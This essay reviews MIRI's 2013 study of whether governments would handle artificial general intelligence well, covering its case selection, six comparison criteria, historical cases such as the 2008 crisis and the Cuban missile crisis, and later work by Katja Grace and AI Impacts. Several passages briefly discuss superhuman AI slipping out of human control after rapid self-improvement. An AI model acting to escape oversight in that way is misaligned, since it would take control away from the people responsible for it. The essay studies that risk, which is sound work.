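# MIRI's 2013 study of how policy-makers would handle AGI

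## What did MIRI want to know, and how did it choose its cases?

In September 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the first findings of a historical project. MIRI wanted to know how well governments would handle the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people and may go on to exceed them. Since nobody could observe this in advance, MIRI studied how governments had handled earlier risks that resembled AGI. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, did the historical research, and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote up the results in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*.

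MIRI had a stake in whether governments would handle AGI well. Its mission was to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", an aim it had pursued since its earlier years as the Singularity Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from those years by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, started from I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then leave human intelligence far behind. By 2013 MIRI focused mainly on mathematical research meant to make such machines safe. That research would be worth much less if governments were going to cope anyway. Sinick argued in a comment that summer that what matters for action is how far anyone can lower the risk, and that extra effort cannot lower it by much if people will by default do the best one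 could hope for.

The leading figures at MIRI did not expect governments to handle AGI well. In October 2013, the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky asked what MIRI was working on and why. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started from the view that civilization did not seem to be handling AI well. MIRI undertook the historical project partly to check that belief.

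### The argument for hope

By early June 2013 Muehlhauser had asked the question on Less Wrong, a discussion forum with close ties to MIRI, under the title *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013). "Elites" covered corporate as well as government leaders. He listed some reasons for worry. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many who had thought AI was close had not taken safety very seriously. Elites had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. AI might also arrive suddenly, with little time to prepare.

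Muehlhauser set this against an argument for hope, whose structure came from Carl Shulman, a former MIRI visiting fellow. Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details, and Muehlhauser called the argument rough and not deductively valid. It starts from the claim that visible signs that powerful AI is near will probably come before AI itself. He gave three reasons. New ideas usually need years of small adjustments before they work. Performance in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly improved smoothly. Tests of whether machines match people at some task shape public perception, and such results should come faster as AI approaches.

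The next claim is that elites who see such signals will probably take safety measures. They had acted on the risk of asteroid impacts and were spending heavily on climate change, and information was becoming easier to get. Leaders would also have a selfish reason to act, since ignoring AI risk endangers them and their own people more than ignoring climate change does.

The argument must still show that the measures would be enough, and for this it relies on several hopes: that leaders can find the best experts through simple markers such as Nobel prizes, that the easiest AI designs to build may also be easy to restrain, that early AI systems can help solve the safety problems of later ones, and that arms races can be overcome.

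Even if each step is probable, the chance that they all hold can be much lower. Suppose signals have an 80% chance of appearing, elites who see them have an 80% chance of taking safety measures, and those measures have an 80% chance of sufficing. The chance that all of this happens is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The overall chance of a good outcome is at least that high, since things might also go well by some other route. These figures are only an illustration, and Muehlhauser put a number on only one of the claims.

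He disputed all of them. He wrote that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning. He also thought there was a more than 10% chance that no visible signals would precede AI, and he expected the elites' safety measures to be insufficient. The 10% figure alone does little to weaken the argument, because signals could still be almost 90% likely. The other replies matter more. Past cases are mainly useful for testing the reply about warnings, since many leaders have been warned and either acted or failed to, but no government has tried to control a machine smarter than its own experts.

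Readers questioned what "visible signals" meant. One asked whether the signals had not already arrived, since machines outdid people at many tasks. Another had taken the phrase to mean signals of danger. The argument holds only if the phrase means danger, because evidence that AI is becoming powerful may attract investment before it attracts caution. The cryptographer Wei Dai described how elites could fail to prepare in time even with steady progress and ample notice. Rewards and punishments, trade and legal institutions would control weaker AI systems, and their success would give elites a false sense of security. Methods that also work on superhuman systems would need long preparation, and elites would not see the need until it was too late to start.

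Before the case studies, Muehlhauser gave his own answer to the question, "probably not", in *Elites and AI* on 15 June 2013. The post collected opinions that he and two interns had found, and he warned that the collection did not represent any particular group. The economist James Miller feared a race in which the United States and China each hurry because neither can trust the other to go slowly. Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI, replied to another pessimist that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, so rivals have a reason to cooperate.

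In the same collection, Sinick takes an optimistic view. Only two nuclear weapons had been used in war, out of stockpiles of more than 10,000, and Sinick took this as a sign that people are better at averting disaster than one might expect. Sinick also argued that AI risk threatens people now alive, so even leaders who care nothing for the distant future have a motive to reduce it. Other readers attacked at length Sinick's claim that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational. The project therefore had a pessimist, Muehlhauser, set the questions and an optimist do the reading. That gave some protection against a foregone conclusion, though Muehlhauser also wrote the summary.

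### From elites to policy-makers

MIRI narrowed its question between June and September. The September post covered only "policy-makers", meaning people in government who decide on laws, budgets and security, and no longer included company leaders. MIRI gave no reason for the change. One quotation from Sinick still uses the older word, "elites", while another has "policy-makers" in square brackets, as an editor's substitution. In June, a reader of *Elites and AI* had suggested a similar change, from "elites and AI" to "government and AI", but doubted whether it was a good one.

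The doubt was reasonable, because some of the worries that Muehlhauser collected in June were about companies. Miller had argued that a firm might gamble on superhuman AI precisely because failure would end the world and leave nobody to bear the loss. The narrower question also fits poorly with the evidence MIRI later used. Sinick's account of the 2008 crisis drew on a list of causes by the economist Alan Blinder, much of which concerns private firms: reckless mortgage lending, poor work by rating agencies, and pay schemes that rewarded gambling. Such failures are evidence about elites in the June sense, but less so about people in government, except where regulators let them happen.

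### How the research was done

Sinick and Muehlhauser worked by email. MIRI promised in advance to publish the whole exchange with only minor editing, so that it could not leave out inconvenient findings. It published after looking at only a few cases because it wanted to learn whether readers thought the project worthwhile and how they would improve it. MIRI said in the post that, with so few cases, it could not yet draw confident conclusions about its main questions.

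The same pair had already used this method in a companion study on whether people can plan usefully for events decades away. MIRI said there that the idea of publishing the emails came from Sinick's earlier exchange with GiveWell about insecticide-treated bed nets. The companion study dealt with the other half of MIRI's problem, because even if governments would handle AGI badly, early work is pointless if nobody can steer distant events. The two men's exchange changed the verdict on one of its cases. In *Can we know what to do about AI?*, an email thread from that study, Muehlhauser (2013) asked Sinick to look into *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resource depletion with a reputation as a failed prophecy. Sinick judged it before reading it. He declared the investigation complete because its authors were about 31 or younger, most had thin credentials, and they seemed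 to have missed the obvious point that people substitute one resource for another. Muehlhauser objected that he and Sinick still did not know whether the analysis had been wrong, and sent him back. Sinick then read the book and found that it discussed substitution at length, that its core claim was conditional (if resource use keeps growing exponentially, collapse is likely by 2100), and that it made no significant predictions that had proved false.

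That reversal is a reason for caution about the project on policy-makers, which relied heavily on what MIRI called shallow investigations. These were quick looks at a case, often through a single book, to decide whether to study it further. Sinick studied the financial crisis through Blinder's book and the ozone problem through the first 100 pages of another book.

The cases came from brainstorming. In June Muehlhauser had suggested nuclear weapons, climate change, recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, ozone-depleting chemicals, asteroids, cyberterrorism, the Spanish flu, the 2008 crisis and large wars, and asked readers for more. One reader mentioned the US Congress's neglect of geomagnetic storms, solar disturbances that can damage power grids. By September Sinick had looked at climate change, the financial crisis, geomagnetic storms and the eradication of smallpox, and more briefly at cyberwarfare,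 ozone depletion and the Cuban missile crisis. Pandemics, nuclear proliferation, recombinant DNA and several others remained on a list for later.

MIRI did not use a sampling rule to choose these cases, and it partly knew the outcomes beforehand. Muehlhauser had already cited the financial crisis and climate change as failures when he first posed the question. In September, MIRI had yet to study asteroids, which the argument for hope offered as a success. The set did include successes, such as smallpox and ozone depletion, but MIRI could not treat the share of good outcomes among its cases as an estimate of how often governments succeed. A reader had made a similar point about the planning project in a comment on Sinick's introduction to it, also titled *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013). The reader argued that famous cases are famous because of how they turned out, so the ratio of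 successes to failures among them is almost meaningless, but thought that systematic differences between the successes and the failures could still be instructive.

### The six criteria

To decide which cases deserved attention, Muehlhauser and Sinick listed six features of AGI. A past case that largely shared them, they reasoned, should shed light on how policy-makers would deal with AGI:

1. AGI may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time.
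2. The world may have very limited experience with it when it does.
3. A good outcome may require solving a difficult global coordination problem.
4. Adequate preparation may take a great deal of careful work, begun long before the threat arrives.
5. Policy-makers themselves stand to gain or lose a great deal, which gives them a strong incentive to get the problem solved.
6. A bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would bring global humanitarian benefit.

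MIRI explained its criteria more fully in the second email of the exchange. The explanations below rely on the published summary, which gives each criterion one line and then shows how it was used to score cases.

The criteria on timing, inexperience, coordination and advance work all concern how hard the problem is. A government can plan backwards from a threat's known date, but AGI has no known date. Smallpox doesn't meet the timing criterion because it had existed for millennia before anyone tried to eradicate it. The inexperience criterion excludes risks that governments have learned to manage by trial and error. In a coordination problem, all would gain by acting together but each has reason not to act alone, as in Miller's race between the United States and China. The criterion on advance work separates foresight from quick reaction, because a government may respond well to emergencies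 and still neglect a problem that needs ten years of research first.

Incentives and scale both affect how motivated leaders are to act. If leaders had little to lose, their inaction may reflect indifference rather than incompetence, and MIRI wanted to measure competence. This was a large part of why it set climate change aside, since the harm falls mostly on poor people in poor countries. Similarly, neglect of a modest risk is weak evidence of how governments would treat an enormous one.

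The criterion on incentives is the least secure of the six. It predicts how policy-makers will see their own interests, and MIRI stated it without the "may" that it attached to the criteria on difficulty. Commenters on the June post had already disagreed about the idea behind it. One called it obviously false, arguing that whoever is cautious gives up money, pride or the chance to publish first, while the danger is spread over the whole world, as with climate change. Another answered that climate change does not threaten most decision-makers or their families with death, whereas AI would. The objector replied that this threat moves people only if they believe in it, and that those with something to gain from disbelief had so far disbelieved.

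Sinick's own analysis supports the objector. Writing about the financial crisis, Sinick noted that people who think AI risk is large may act to save themselves, but that people who think it is small may leave it to someone else. Policy-makers' incentive to act therefore depends on whether they recognise the danger, which was one of the things the project set out to learn. If they do not, their situation looks much more like the one they face with climate change, and MIRI loses one of its main reasons for discounting that case.

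MIRI also required cases to "largely" share the criteria, without saying how many they had to meet or which counted most. It dropped geomagnetic storms only because their scale fell short of AGI's, but kept the financial crisis, which also fell short, because the gap was smaller. Both decisions are defensible, but another researcher using the same criteria could have decided differently.

MIRI's scoring also didn't consider whether a case was easier or harder than AGI. MIRI marked the financial crisis down because such crises recur and because preventing this one required national coordination more than global. Both differences made the crisis an easier problem than AGI, so governments' failure to prevent it is, if anything, stronger grounds for doubting that they would manage AGI. Success at an easier problem, however, shows little about whether governments could solve a harder one.

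Finally, a case can match AGI closely and still teach very little, because the six criteria cover only how much a case resembles AGI and leave out how much anyone can find out about it. The Cuban missile crisis had the scale and the personal stakes that climate change lacked, but Sinick found it difficult to say how likely it was to end in nuclear war, and a judgement of how well leaders handled it depends partly on that probability. One commenter pointed out that survival complicates the estimate, since people can only look back on crises they survived. Another replied that this distortion is small, because even a full nuclear exchange would probably have spared most of humanity. On cyberwarfare, experts disagreed so much about the size of the threat that forming a well-informed view would have taken dozens of hours of research. Muehlhauser knew of the general difficulty, and for the planning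 project he had asked Sinick to read two chapters by the psychologist Philip Tetlock on how hard it is to establish what would have happened if people had acted differently.

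## What did the past cases show?

Jonah Sinick had looked at seven cases by September 2013. MIRI judged that climate change, geomagnetic storms and the eradication of smallpox were poor guides to how governments would handle AGI. It saw the 2008 financial crisis as a small reason for worry. It wanted more work on cyberwarfare, ozone depletion and the Cuban missile crisis, though Sinick drew a tentative conclusion about the missile crisis.

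### The three poor guides

Leaders who neglect climate change mostly put other people at risk, so their inaction is weak evidence about their competence. Sinick expected warming to cost the poorest people about 20% of GDP a year in the median case. He also cited an estimate by the economist Indur Goklany that warming would cause only 13% of deaths from hunger, malaria and extreme weather up to 2085.

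The remaining concern was the tail risk, the small chance that warming turns out far worse than expected. Sinick found few credentialed scientists who thought that a temperature rise at the 95th percentile of forecasts for 2100 would do more than begin to make some regions uninhabitable. But he treated a 1% chance of catastrophe as serious in the case of Cuba, so by the same standard he should also have considered the one-in-twenty chance of warming beyond the 95th percentile.

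MIRI also relied on a quotation that it credited to "the 5th IPCC", the fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. According to the quotation, a runaway greenhouse effect like that of Venus has "virtually no chance of being induced by anthropogenic activities". The attribution cannot be right, because MIRI published its post on 12 September 2013 and the IPCC did not release the first volume of that report until late that month. The wording appears to come from a 2009 planning paper about what the report should cover. MIRI used the quotation to show that climate change is very unlikely to cause human extinction, but the quotation is only about a runaway greenhouse effect, and warming could be catastrophic without one.

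The climate case may still be useful for its timing, which does not depend on who suffers from climate change. People began to see a possible problem in the early 1970s, when it was unclear whether human activity was warming or cooling the planet. The IPCC reported substantial man-made warming in 1990, and MIRI dated a strong scientific consensus to 2001. Experts therefore took about thirty years to agree, and leaders facing AGI might have to act long before their advisers reach a consensus.

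MIRI excluded geomagnetic storms because their expected losses were too small. Sinick found estimates ranging from $30 million to $30 billion a year. Even at the highest estimate, losses over fifty years would total $1.5 trillion. MIRI treated the 2008 financial crisis as roughly a once-in-fifty-years event and put its cost at about $13 trillion for Americans alone, nearly nine times as much.

However, a smaller risk may be just as good a guide to how governments behave. Governments have limited attention, so ignoring a small problem can be sensible, depending on what protection costs. Suppose, for illustration, that $1 billion a year would prevent most of a $30 billion annual loss. A government that did not spend it would be handling a fairly easy problem badly. Severe solar storms also resemble AGI, and differ from financial crises, in that governments have so little experience of them.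 The Carrington Event, the standard example, struck in 1859, before modern power grids existed. MIRI did not report what governments had done to prepare for another, so the case does not show whether they handled the risk well.

The global campaign against smallpox was a clear success. In 1979 it eradicated a disease that had killed more than 500 million people over several millennia. But MIRI found the case only somewhat similar to AGI. The table compares MIRI's assessments of smallpox and the financial crisis.

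| Criterion | Smallpox eradication | 2008 financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable timing | No: the disease was millennia old | Largely: the crisis was unexpected, though such crises recur |
| Little experience | Partly: nobody had eradicated a disease, but several countries had eliminated smallpox at home | Partly: new in degree, not in kind |
| Global coordination | Yes, but of a different sort | National more than global |
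| Long advance work | Partly: most of it came before the campaign began | Unknown |
| Leaders' own incentives | Financial: countries could stop paying for vaccination | Reputation, but not survival |
| Global scale | Yes: about 2 million deaths a year by 1966 | Large, but well short of AGI |

The financial incentive to eradicate smallpox was modest. The United States spent about $100 million on routine smallpox vaccination in 1968, and could save that money once the virus was gone. Smallpox also differs from AGI in a more basic way that the six criteria don't cover. Health officials who failed to clear smallpox from a country could try again the next year with the same vaccine, but a government that loses control of AGI may not get a second attempt.

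### The 2008 financial crisis

The financial crisis is only loosely analogous to AGI, but Sinick thought the poor decisions before it posed "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal with AI risk successfully. He argued that the scale of the crisis was not trivial even compared with AI risk, if future generations are not counted. Unlike climate change, the crisis also hurt a large share of powerful people. Recessions are bad for most businesses and workers, so many influential people had reason to prevent this one, but they failed to recognise the danger, coordinate and stop it.

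Sinick's main reason was that the causes of the failure might recur with AI. One was overconfidence and neglect of tail risk. Brooksley Born, who headed the US regulator of futures markets in the late 1990s, had warned about investing with too much borrowed money. Lawrence Summers, then a senior Treasury official, and others ignored her warnings. Sinick wrote that if that account is true, people in power are notably prone to overconfidence and neglecting tail risk, and avoiding both may be crucial with AI.

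The Born episode is weaker evidence than it looks, because people remember it for how it turned out. Knowing whether officials neglect tail risks would require counting how many equally credible warnings they heard and how many of those were groundless, which Sinick did not attempt. An official who ignores ten warnings, nine of them false, may have made a defensible bet that went badly.

He also thought that some risks had gone unaddressed because no agency had the job of handling them. Responsibility was spread across many kinds of actors, and each could assume the problem was someone else's. This cause probably applies to AI better than overconfidence does. A new technology can easily fall outside the remit of every existing agency, and anyone can check whether an agency has the task before learning which warnings were right.

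A reader of the copy that MIRI posted on Less Wrong added another cause. People were making money from the boom and did not want it to end. Their work was also highly technical, so it attracted people whose skills might have helped to reduce the risk. If systems just short of AGI are lucrative in the same way, as the reader expected, the people best placed to see the danger will have the most to lose by acting on it.

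Another reader recommended a paper arguing that the basic problem in 2008 was over-optimism about house prices, and that differences in who knew what mattered little. On that view, lenders, investors and regulators largely shared a mistaken belief, and clearer responsibilities would have helped less than Sinick's account implies.

Sinick relied only on Blinder's book, *After the Music Stopped*, for all of this. Blinder had been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for a year and a half under President Clinton and was well informed. But economists disagree about what caused the crisis, and MIRI said that anyone drawing firm conclusions should consult many more sources.

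Sinick also judged only the decisions that led to the crisis, not the rescue that followed. That is the right test if the world could not recover from the first serious failure with AGI. But if weaker AI systems cause smaller disasters first, how well governments repair the damage and change the rules afterwards matters a great deal.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. After thirteen days, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

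In its list of results, MIRI wrote that this case needed more study before it could offer even "initial thoughts". But later in the same post, it quoted Sinick's conclusion that even if the chance of all-out nuclear war was only about 1%, the risk was great enough for the leaders' conduct to count as evidence against elites handling AI well. MIRI called this a guess, but it was the project's second negative finding, and the list left it out.

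Estimates of the danger of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis vary widely. Kennedy put the odds "between one out of three and even", according to Russia Matters' *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds*. Voorhees argues in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers*, according to a reviewer, that there was never any real danger, because both leaders were determined to avoid war and strong enough at home to do so. The same reviewer doubts that this will change the consensus among historians that the world was on the brink. The historian Sergey Radchenko argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that nobody can put a number on something that did not happen. He thinks Khrushchev never seriously considered a nuclear strike.

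Much of this disagreement concerns different steps in one sequence of events. Glaeser (2025) judges in *Driving Toward Nuclear War* that Kennedy would more likely than not have ordered an invasion of Cuba if Khrushchev had held out. Morgan (2023) writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that Soviet forces would then probably have used short-range nuclear weapons. They had at least 104 warheads for these weapons on the island, which American officials did not learn about for thirty years. Morgan thinks escalation to full-scale nuclear war would have been less likely but possible.

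Suppose there was a 15% chance that Khrushchev would hold out, a 60% chance that Kennedy would then invade, a 60% chance that Soviet troops would respond with nuclear weapons, and a 20% chance that this would become an all-out war. Multiplying these gives 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 1%. The figures are invented and leave out accidents, but they show that one can reach Sinick's 1% without taking an alarmist view of any single step. The result depends heavily on how ready Khrushchev was to settle, and someone who agrees with Voorhees would lower the 15%.

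Even a 1% chance of nuclear war is a serious risk because the possible loss is so large. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, notes that estimates of worldwide casualties ran to hundreds of millions. At 300 million, a 1% chance amounts to 3 million expected casualties. Glaeser describes the strategic and political gains at stake as relatively minor. Kennedy had publicly warned against offensive missiles in Cuba. According to Katzenstein, his speechwriter Ted Sorensen said that if Kennedy had known there were forty, he might have drawn the line at a hundred.

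Still, the risk counts against the leaders only to the extent that they could have avoided it, and backing down can also lead to war later. Radchenko argues in the Engelsberg Ideas essay that Kennedy's firmness made war less likely in the long run, because Khrushchev resolved not to take such a risk again and soon agreed to a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Sinick's argument is therefore strongest when applied to the decisions that caused the crisis.

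Those decisions were poor. Khrushchev sent the missiles without consulting his intelligence analysts and despite his foreign minister's warning of a political explosion in the United States. Radchenko and his fellow historian Vladislav Zubok, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, call the deployment "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble". Soviet troops apparently had not realised that the tropical climate would ruin their equipment. Morgan finds that the American military chiefs pressed for an invasion without weighing the chance that short-range nuclear weapons were already on the island.

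Kennedy and Khrushchev both did better once the danger was plain. Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike, kept asking what Khrushchev wanted, and gave up the missiles in Turkey against the advice of most of his committee. In Bristol Ideas' *What Are the Lessons for Today of the 1962 Nuclear Crisis?*, the historian Serhii Plokhy judges that the two men avoided nuclear war after making "almost every mistake conceivable". This is a mixed result for AGI. Personal stakes did make the leaders think more carefully, but only after they had created the danger, and they still had days to retreat.

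The leaders were also not fully in control. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane, although Khrushchev had forbidden it. Glaeser argues that each leader struggled to control his own deployed forces while assuming that the other controlled his, and so mistook local actions for deliberate moves. He wants historians to spend less effort grading individual decisions and more studying the arrangements that made blunders likely. MIRI asks how well policy-makers will cope, which can lead to the same grading of decisions, but competent leaders may still fail if their subordinates or machines can act without them.

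### How far should such cases move a belief?

Among the briefly studied cases, the response to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was the best candidate for a success. MIRI thought policy-makers might have solved this global problem surprisingly fast, but noted a debate over whether they had acted promptly enough. Experts disagreed so much about cyberwarfare that Sinick could not judge the threat, let alone the response. The past cases therefore included two failures of uncertain weight and one possible success that nobody had yet assessed.

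An example with invented numbers shows how little one such failure should change a person's mind. Suppose someone is 50% confident that governments will handle AGI well, and that a failure like that of 2008 is 1.5 times as likely from governments that will handle AGI badly as from governments that will handle it well. The odds of good to bad handling start at 1 to 1 and become 1 to 1.5, so confidence falls to 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. A second, independent failure that is equally strong evidence would lower it to about 31%, and a success that is equally strong evidence in the other direction would then bring it back to 40%.

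Even the figure of 1.5 may be too high, because researchers are less likely to hear about disasters that were prevented. Few people write books about a crash that a regulator averted. If governments averted nine disasters out of ten, a researcher who picked cases from memory would still mostly find the ones they failed to avert. Such a researcher would find a striking failure whether governments were generally good or bad at preventing disasters, so finding one should hardly change anyone's confidence. A fairer test would start from a list of warnings made at some past date, chosen without regard to what came of them, and follow each one up.

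The distortion runs in both directions. Near-disasters can go unnoticed, as the Soviet warheads in Cuba did for three decades, and a government then gets credit for safety that it owed partly to luck. But historians also have reasons to dramatise the near-disasters they find. Radchenko wrote for Engelsberg Ideas that the public wants drama and that a historian who stresses the danger seems responsible.

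Readers on Less Wrong thought MIRI had overlooked better cases. One asked why it had left out the world wars, since establishment figures such as the economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted the second one decades ahead and nobody had averted it. Muehlhauser had included large wars among his suggestions in June, and MIRI did not explain why it had not pursued them. The wars had the scale and personal stakes that the financial crisis lacked. But Keynes's forecast raises the same difficulty as Born's warnings, since one would need to know how many wars equally prominent people had wrongly predicted.

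Another reader called the invention of nuclear weapons "the overwhelmingly best case study". It began with a new scientific insight, brought both great promise and a possible threat to human existence, and gave a large advantage to whoever finished first, perhaps even with a lead of less than a year. A state could do the work in secret. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, is also extensively documented. The Cuban crisis is a poor substitute because governments had lived with nuclear weapons for seventeen years by 1962, and MIRI wanted to know how they cope with something new. The reader saw one important difference, which is that the world was already at war when scientists developed the bomb, so policy-makers had a different mindset and different incentives.

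## What became of the project and its method?

MIRI published its 2013 post as "initial findings" and left several cases for later, but no final report is known. In February 2014, Muehlhauser reviewed the previous year's research in MIRI's *2013 in review*. He counted the post among nine in-depth blog posts and mentioned no sequel.

He had meant the post to test MIRI's assumptions, but he thought it had taken only "small steps" towards a good test, because strong tests that require few resources are hard to find. A typical in-depth post had taken between 10 and 60 hours of work, while an interview with an expert took a few hours and met some of the same goals. He concluded that MIRI should explain what people in the field already knew and describe open questions for others to study, rather than run large strategic projects itself.

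Muehlhauser also guessed that, for such questions, it might take ten PhD theses to get a 2:1 update about one important variable, enough to raise a 50% belief to 67%. By that standard, even the 1.5:1 update assumed earlier for the 2008 crisis looks too high.

### Collecting cases without analysing them

In September 2013 Muehlhauser began listening to audiobooks at double speed, and he posted passages from them as comments under *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*. He described this as continuing the project, but only its "collection" stage and not its "analysis" stage.

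Muehlhauser picked most of the books for their case studies of policy-making, power, scientific research and technology. They included Schlosser's *Command and Control*, on nuclear weapons accidents, and Lewis's *The Big Short*, on the 2008 financial crisis. He rated a few of the books outstanding, including Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. He had asked Sinick to read it for the planning project, but Sinick admitted in August 2013 that he had not, in emails that Muehlhauser published.

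The collection cannot replace the missing analysis. Muehlhauser found his first titles by browsing the 2,000 best-selling nonfiction audiobooks on Audible, so their popularity partly influenced which episodes he came across. In the 2014 review, he claimed only that learning facts about relevant fields probably improves one's intuitions, even if one cannot say in advance which beliefs will change. He may well be right, but other people cannot check those intuitions.

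### Why MIRI preferred technical research

MIRI's move towards technical work came before the 2013 findings, so the findings did not cause it. MIRI (2013) set out its new priorities in April, two months before Muehlhauser asked readers for historical cases.

The reasons came up on 27 October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky of GiveWell and two young Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. (Amodei now runs the AI company Anthropic.) Because he was pessimistic about civilization, Yudkowsky concluded that MIRI should do the job itself, by finding people who could map the theoretical problems and raising the money to pay them.

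Muehlhauser said that his own reasons were different and more varied. He agreed that nobody else would make the technical progress. He also expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to design safe systems. Technical problems drew more attention from academics and attracted stronger thinkers, whom he hoped to interest in strategy as well. Other organisations had meanwhile taken over much of the strategic work. Most of these reasons concern what a small nonprofit does best, and they would hold even if governments were quite competent.

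According to the transcript from Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky also said he would have been much more optimistic about civilization if he had expected a series of AI disasters, each bigger than the last, that people could plot on a chart before the worst one arrived. He did not expect this, because he thought the decisive problems would appear only once an AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. His disagreement with the argument for hope was therefore largely about whether there would be visible warnings. Studying how governments treated smallpox or mortgage lending could not settle that, since it depends on how AI will develop.

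Karnofsky and Amodei also disagreed with Yudkowsky on a question closer to the project's subject. They thought it relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety with useful action, and he thought it hard. Past cases could provide evidence on this question. Yet MIRI's published summary of the disagreements (2014) does not mention the case studies, although they had appeared six weeks before the meeting.

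By June 2014 MIRI was winding down this kind of work. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI would finish a few pending strategic projects and then leave most such research to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and others. MIRI wanted to have an answer for AI researchers who found the problem important and who, he had heard, were starting to ask what they and their students could work on.

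### Szilárd, dismissed and then studied

MIRI did finish two historical projects. Katja Grace, a research assistant there, wrote long reports on the physicist Leó Szilárd and on the Asilomar conference, both published in 2015. She had begun by April 2014, the date of *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, her conversation with a historian of nuclear secrecy.

Szilárd worked out in the early 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and patented the idea in secret. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had once drafted a paragraph that used him as an example of successful foresight, but cut it because they had no time to check the story. In June 2013 Muehlhauser asked Sinick to look into it for the planning project. Sinick replied that the prediction was trivial, because anything that releases a huge amount of concentrated energy can destroy things, and a Jewish refugee from the Nazis would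 obviously not want them to have it. Within an hour and a half, Muehlhauser agreed that they need not dig deeper.

Grace's report is 72 pages long. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists its main conclusions, with the warning that nobody had separately vetted them. Szilárd was right that a chain reaction could work, that a weapon built on one could have thousands of times the force of any earlier bomb, and that such weapons could matter in the conflict with Germany.

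Sinick judged only the easy part of this forecast, that a chain reaction could be used destructively. That is indeed obvious once someone grants that a chain reaction will work. The hard part was foreseeing in 1934 that one would work. Nobody had yet discovered fission, and most other scientists took little interest in the danger for at least five years, as AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) recounts from Grace's report.

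Grace's findings on whether the foresight did any good are closer to Sinick's low opinion of the case. It is unclear whether Szilárd meant the patent to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, but the patent achieved neither. He later persuaded physicists to withhold many sensitive results. This effort largely failed when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and several countries started weapons programmes after reading it. The secrecy probably slowed the German programme somewhat, but that programme fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. This fits a remark in MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) that concealing a discovery rarely delays progress for long.

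MIRI first looked at the Szilárd case for another reason, but it also bears on the question about policy-makers. The British War Office declined to keep Szilárd's patent secret, but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936, after he had offered it with a letter of support from an Oxford physicist. In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs. Roosevelt demanded action, and the government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. When the scientists then asked for money for experiments, the Army's representative launched into a tirade, according to a passage that Muehlhauser posted from Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Grace found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

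Officials at first did little in response to a correct warning from credible people, which supports Muehlhauser's view that elites often fail to act even when warned. But the United States had a working bomb six years after the letter. Whether officials handled the invention well depends on whether the aim was to win a race or to reduce the danger, and the 2013 criteria do not distinguish between these aims.

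Grace's other subject, the 1975 Asilomar conference, was on MIRI's 2013 list of unexamined cases. Biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. People sometimes cite the meeting as proof that scientists can spot a danger early and contain it. Sinick had read the Wikipedia article and the references it cites, and told Muehlhauser that he had nothing substantive to say. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes a more serious attempt to check whether the basic story is true, which ran to 67 pages and included four interviews, two of them with the organisers David Baltimore and Paul Berg. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) uses the 2013 method of comparing features, but in much greater depth. It begins by asking how closely the episode resembles current preparations for AI, looking first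 at how novel the danger was and how much interest scientists took in it.

### A different set of criteria

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, took the approach further in 2016. It looked for past efforts to reduce a risk that shared six features with AI safety work:

1. The danger is unlike earlier ones.
2. Highly credentialed scientists are not very concerned about it.
3. The prediction is complicated, more so than the basic physics of climate change.
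4. The response is useful for little besides the predicted problem.
5. The response is a single attempt, with little feedback along the way.
6. Action begins at least fifteen years before people expect the event.

These overlap with MIRI's six criteria on novelty and on early work, but they describe the people trying to prevent a disaster, whereas several of MIRI's describe the governments facing it. They omit global coordination, leaders' incentives and the scale of the harm. The change makes sense for a group that wanted to know whether its own kind of work could succeed, but it doesn't help answer the question about policy-makers.

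AI Impacts reasoned more carefully than MIRI had about what it would mean to find few past successes with these features. Either few people have tried or most who tried have failed, and only the second would justify pessimism about AI safety. Two successes would be encouraging if there had been four attempts, but not if there had been two hundred.

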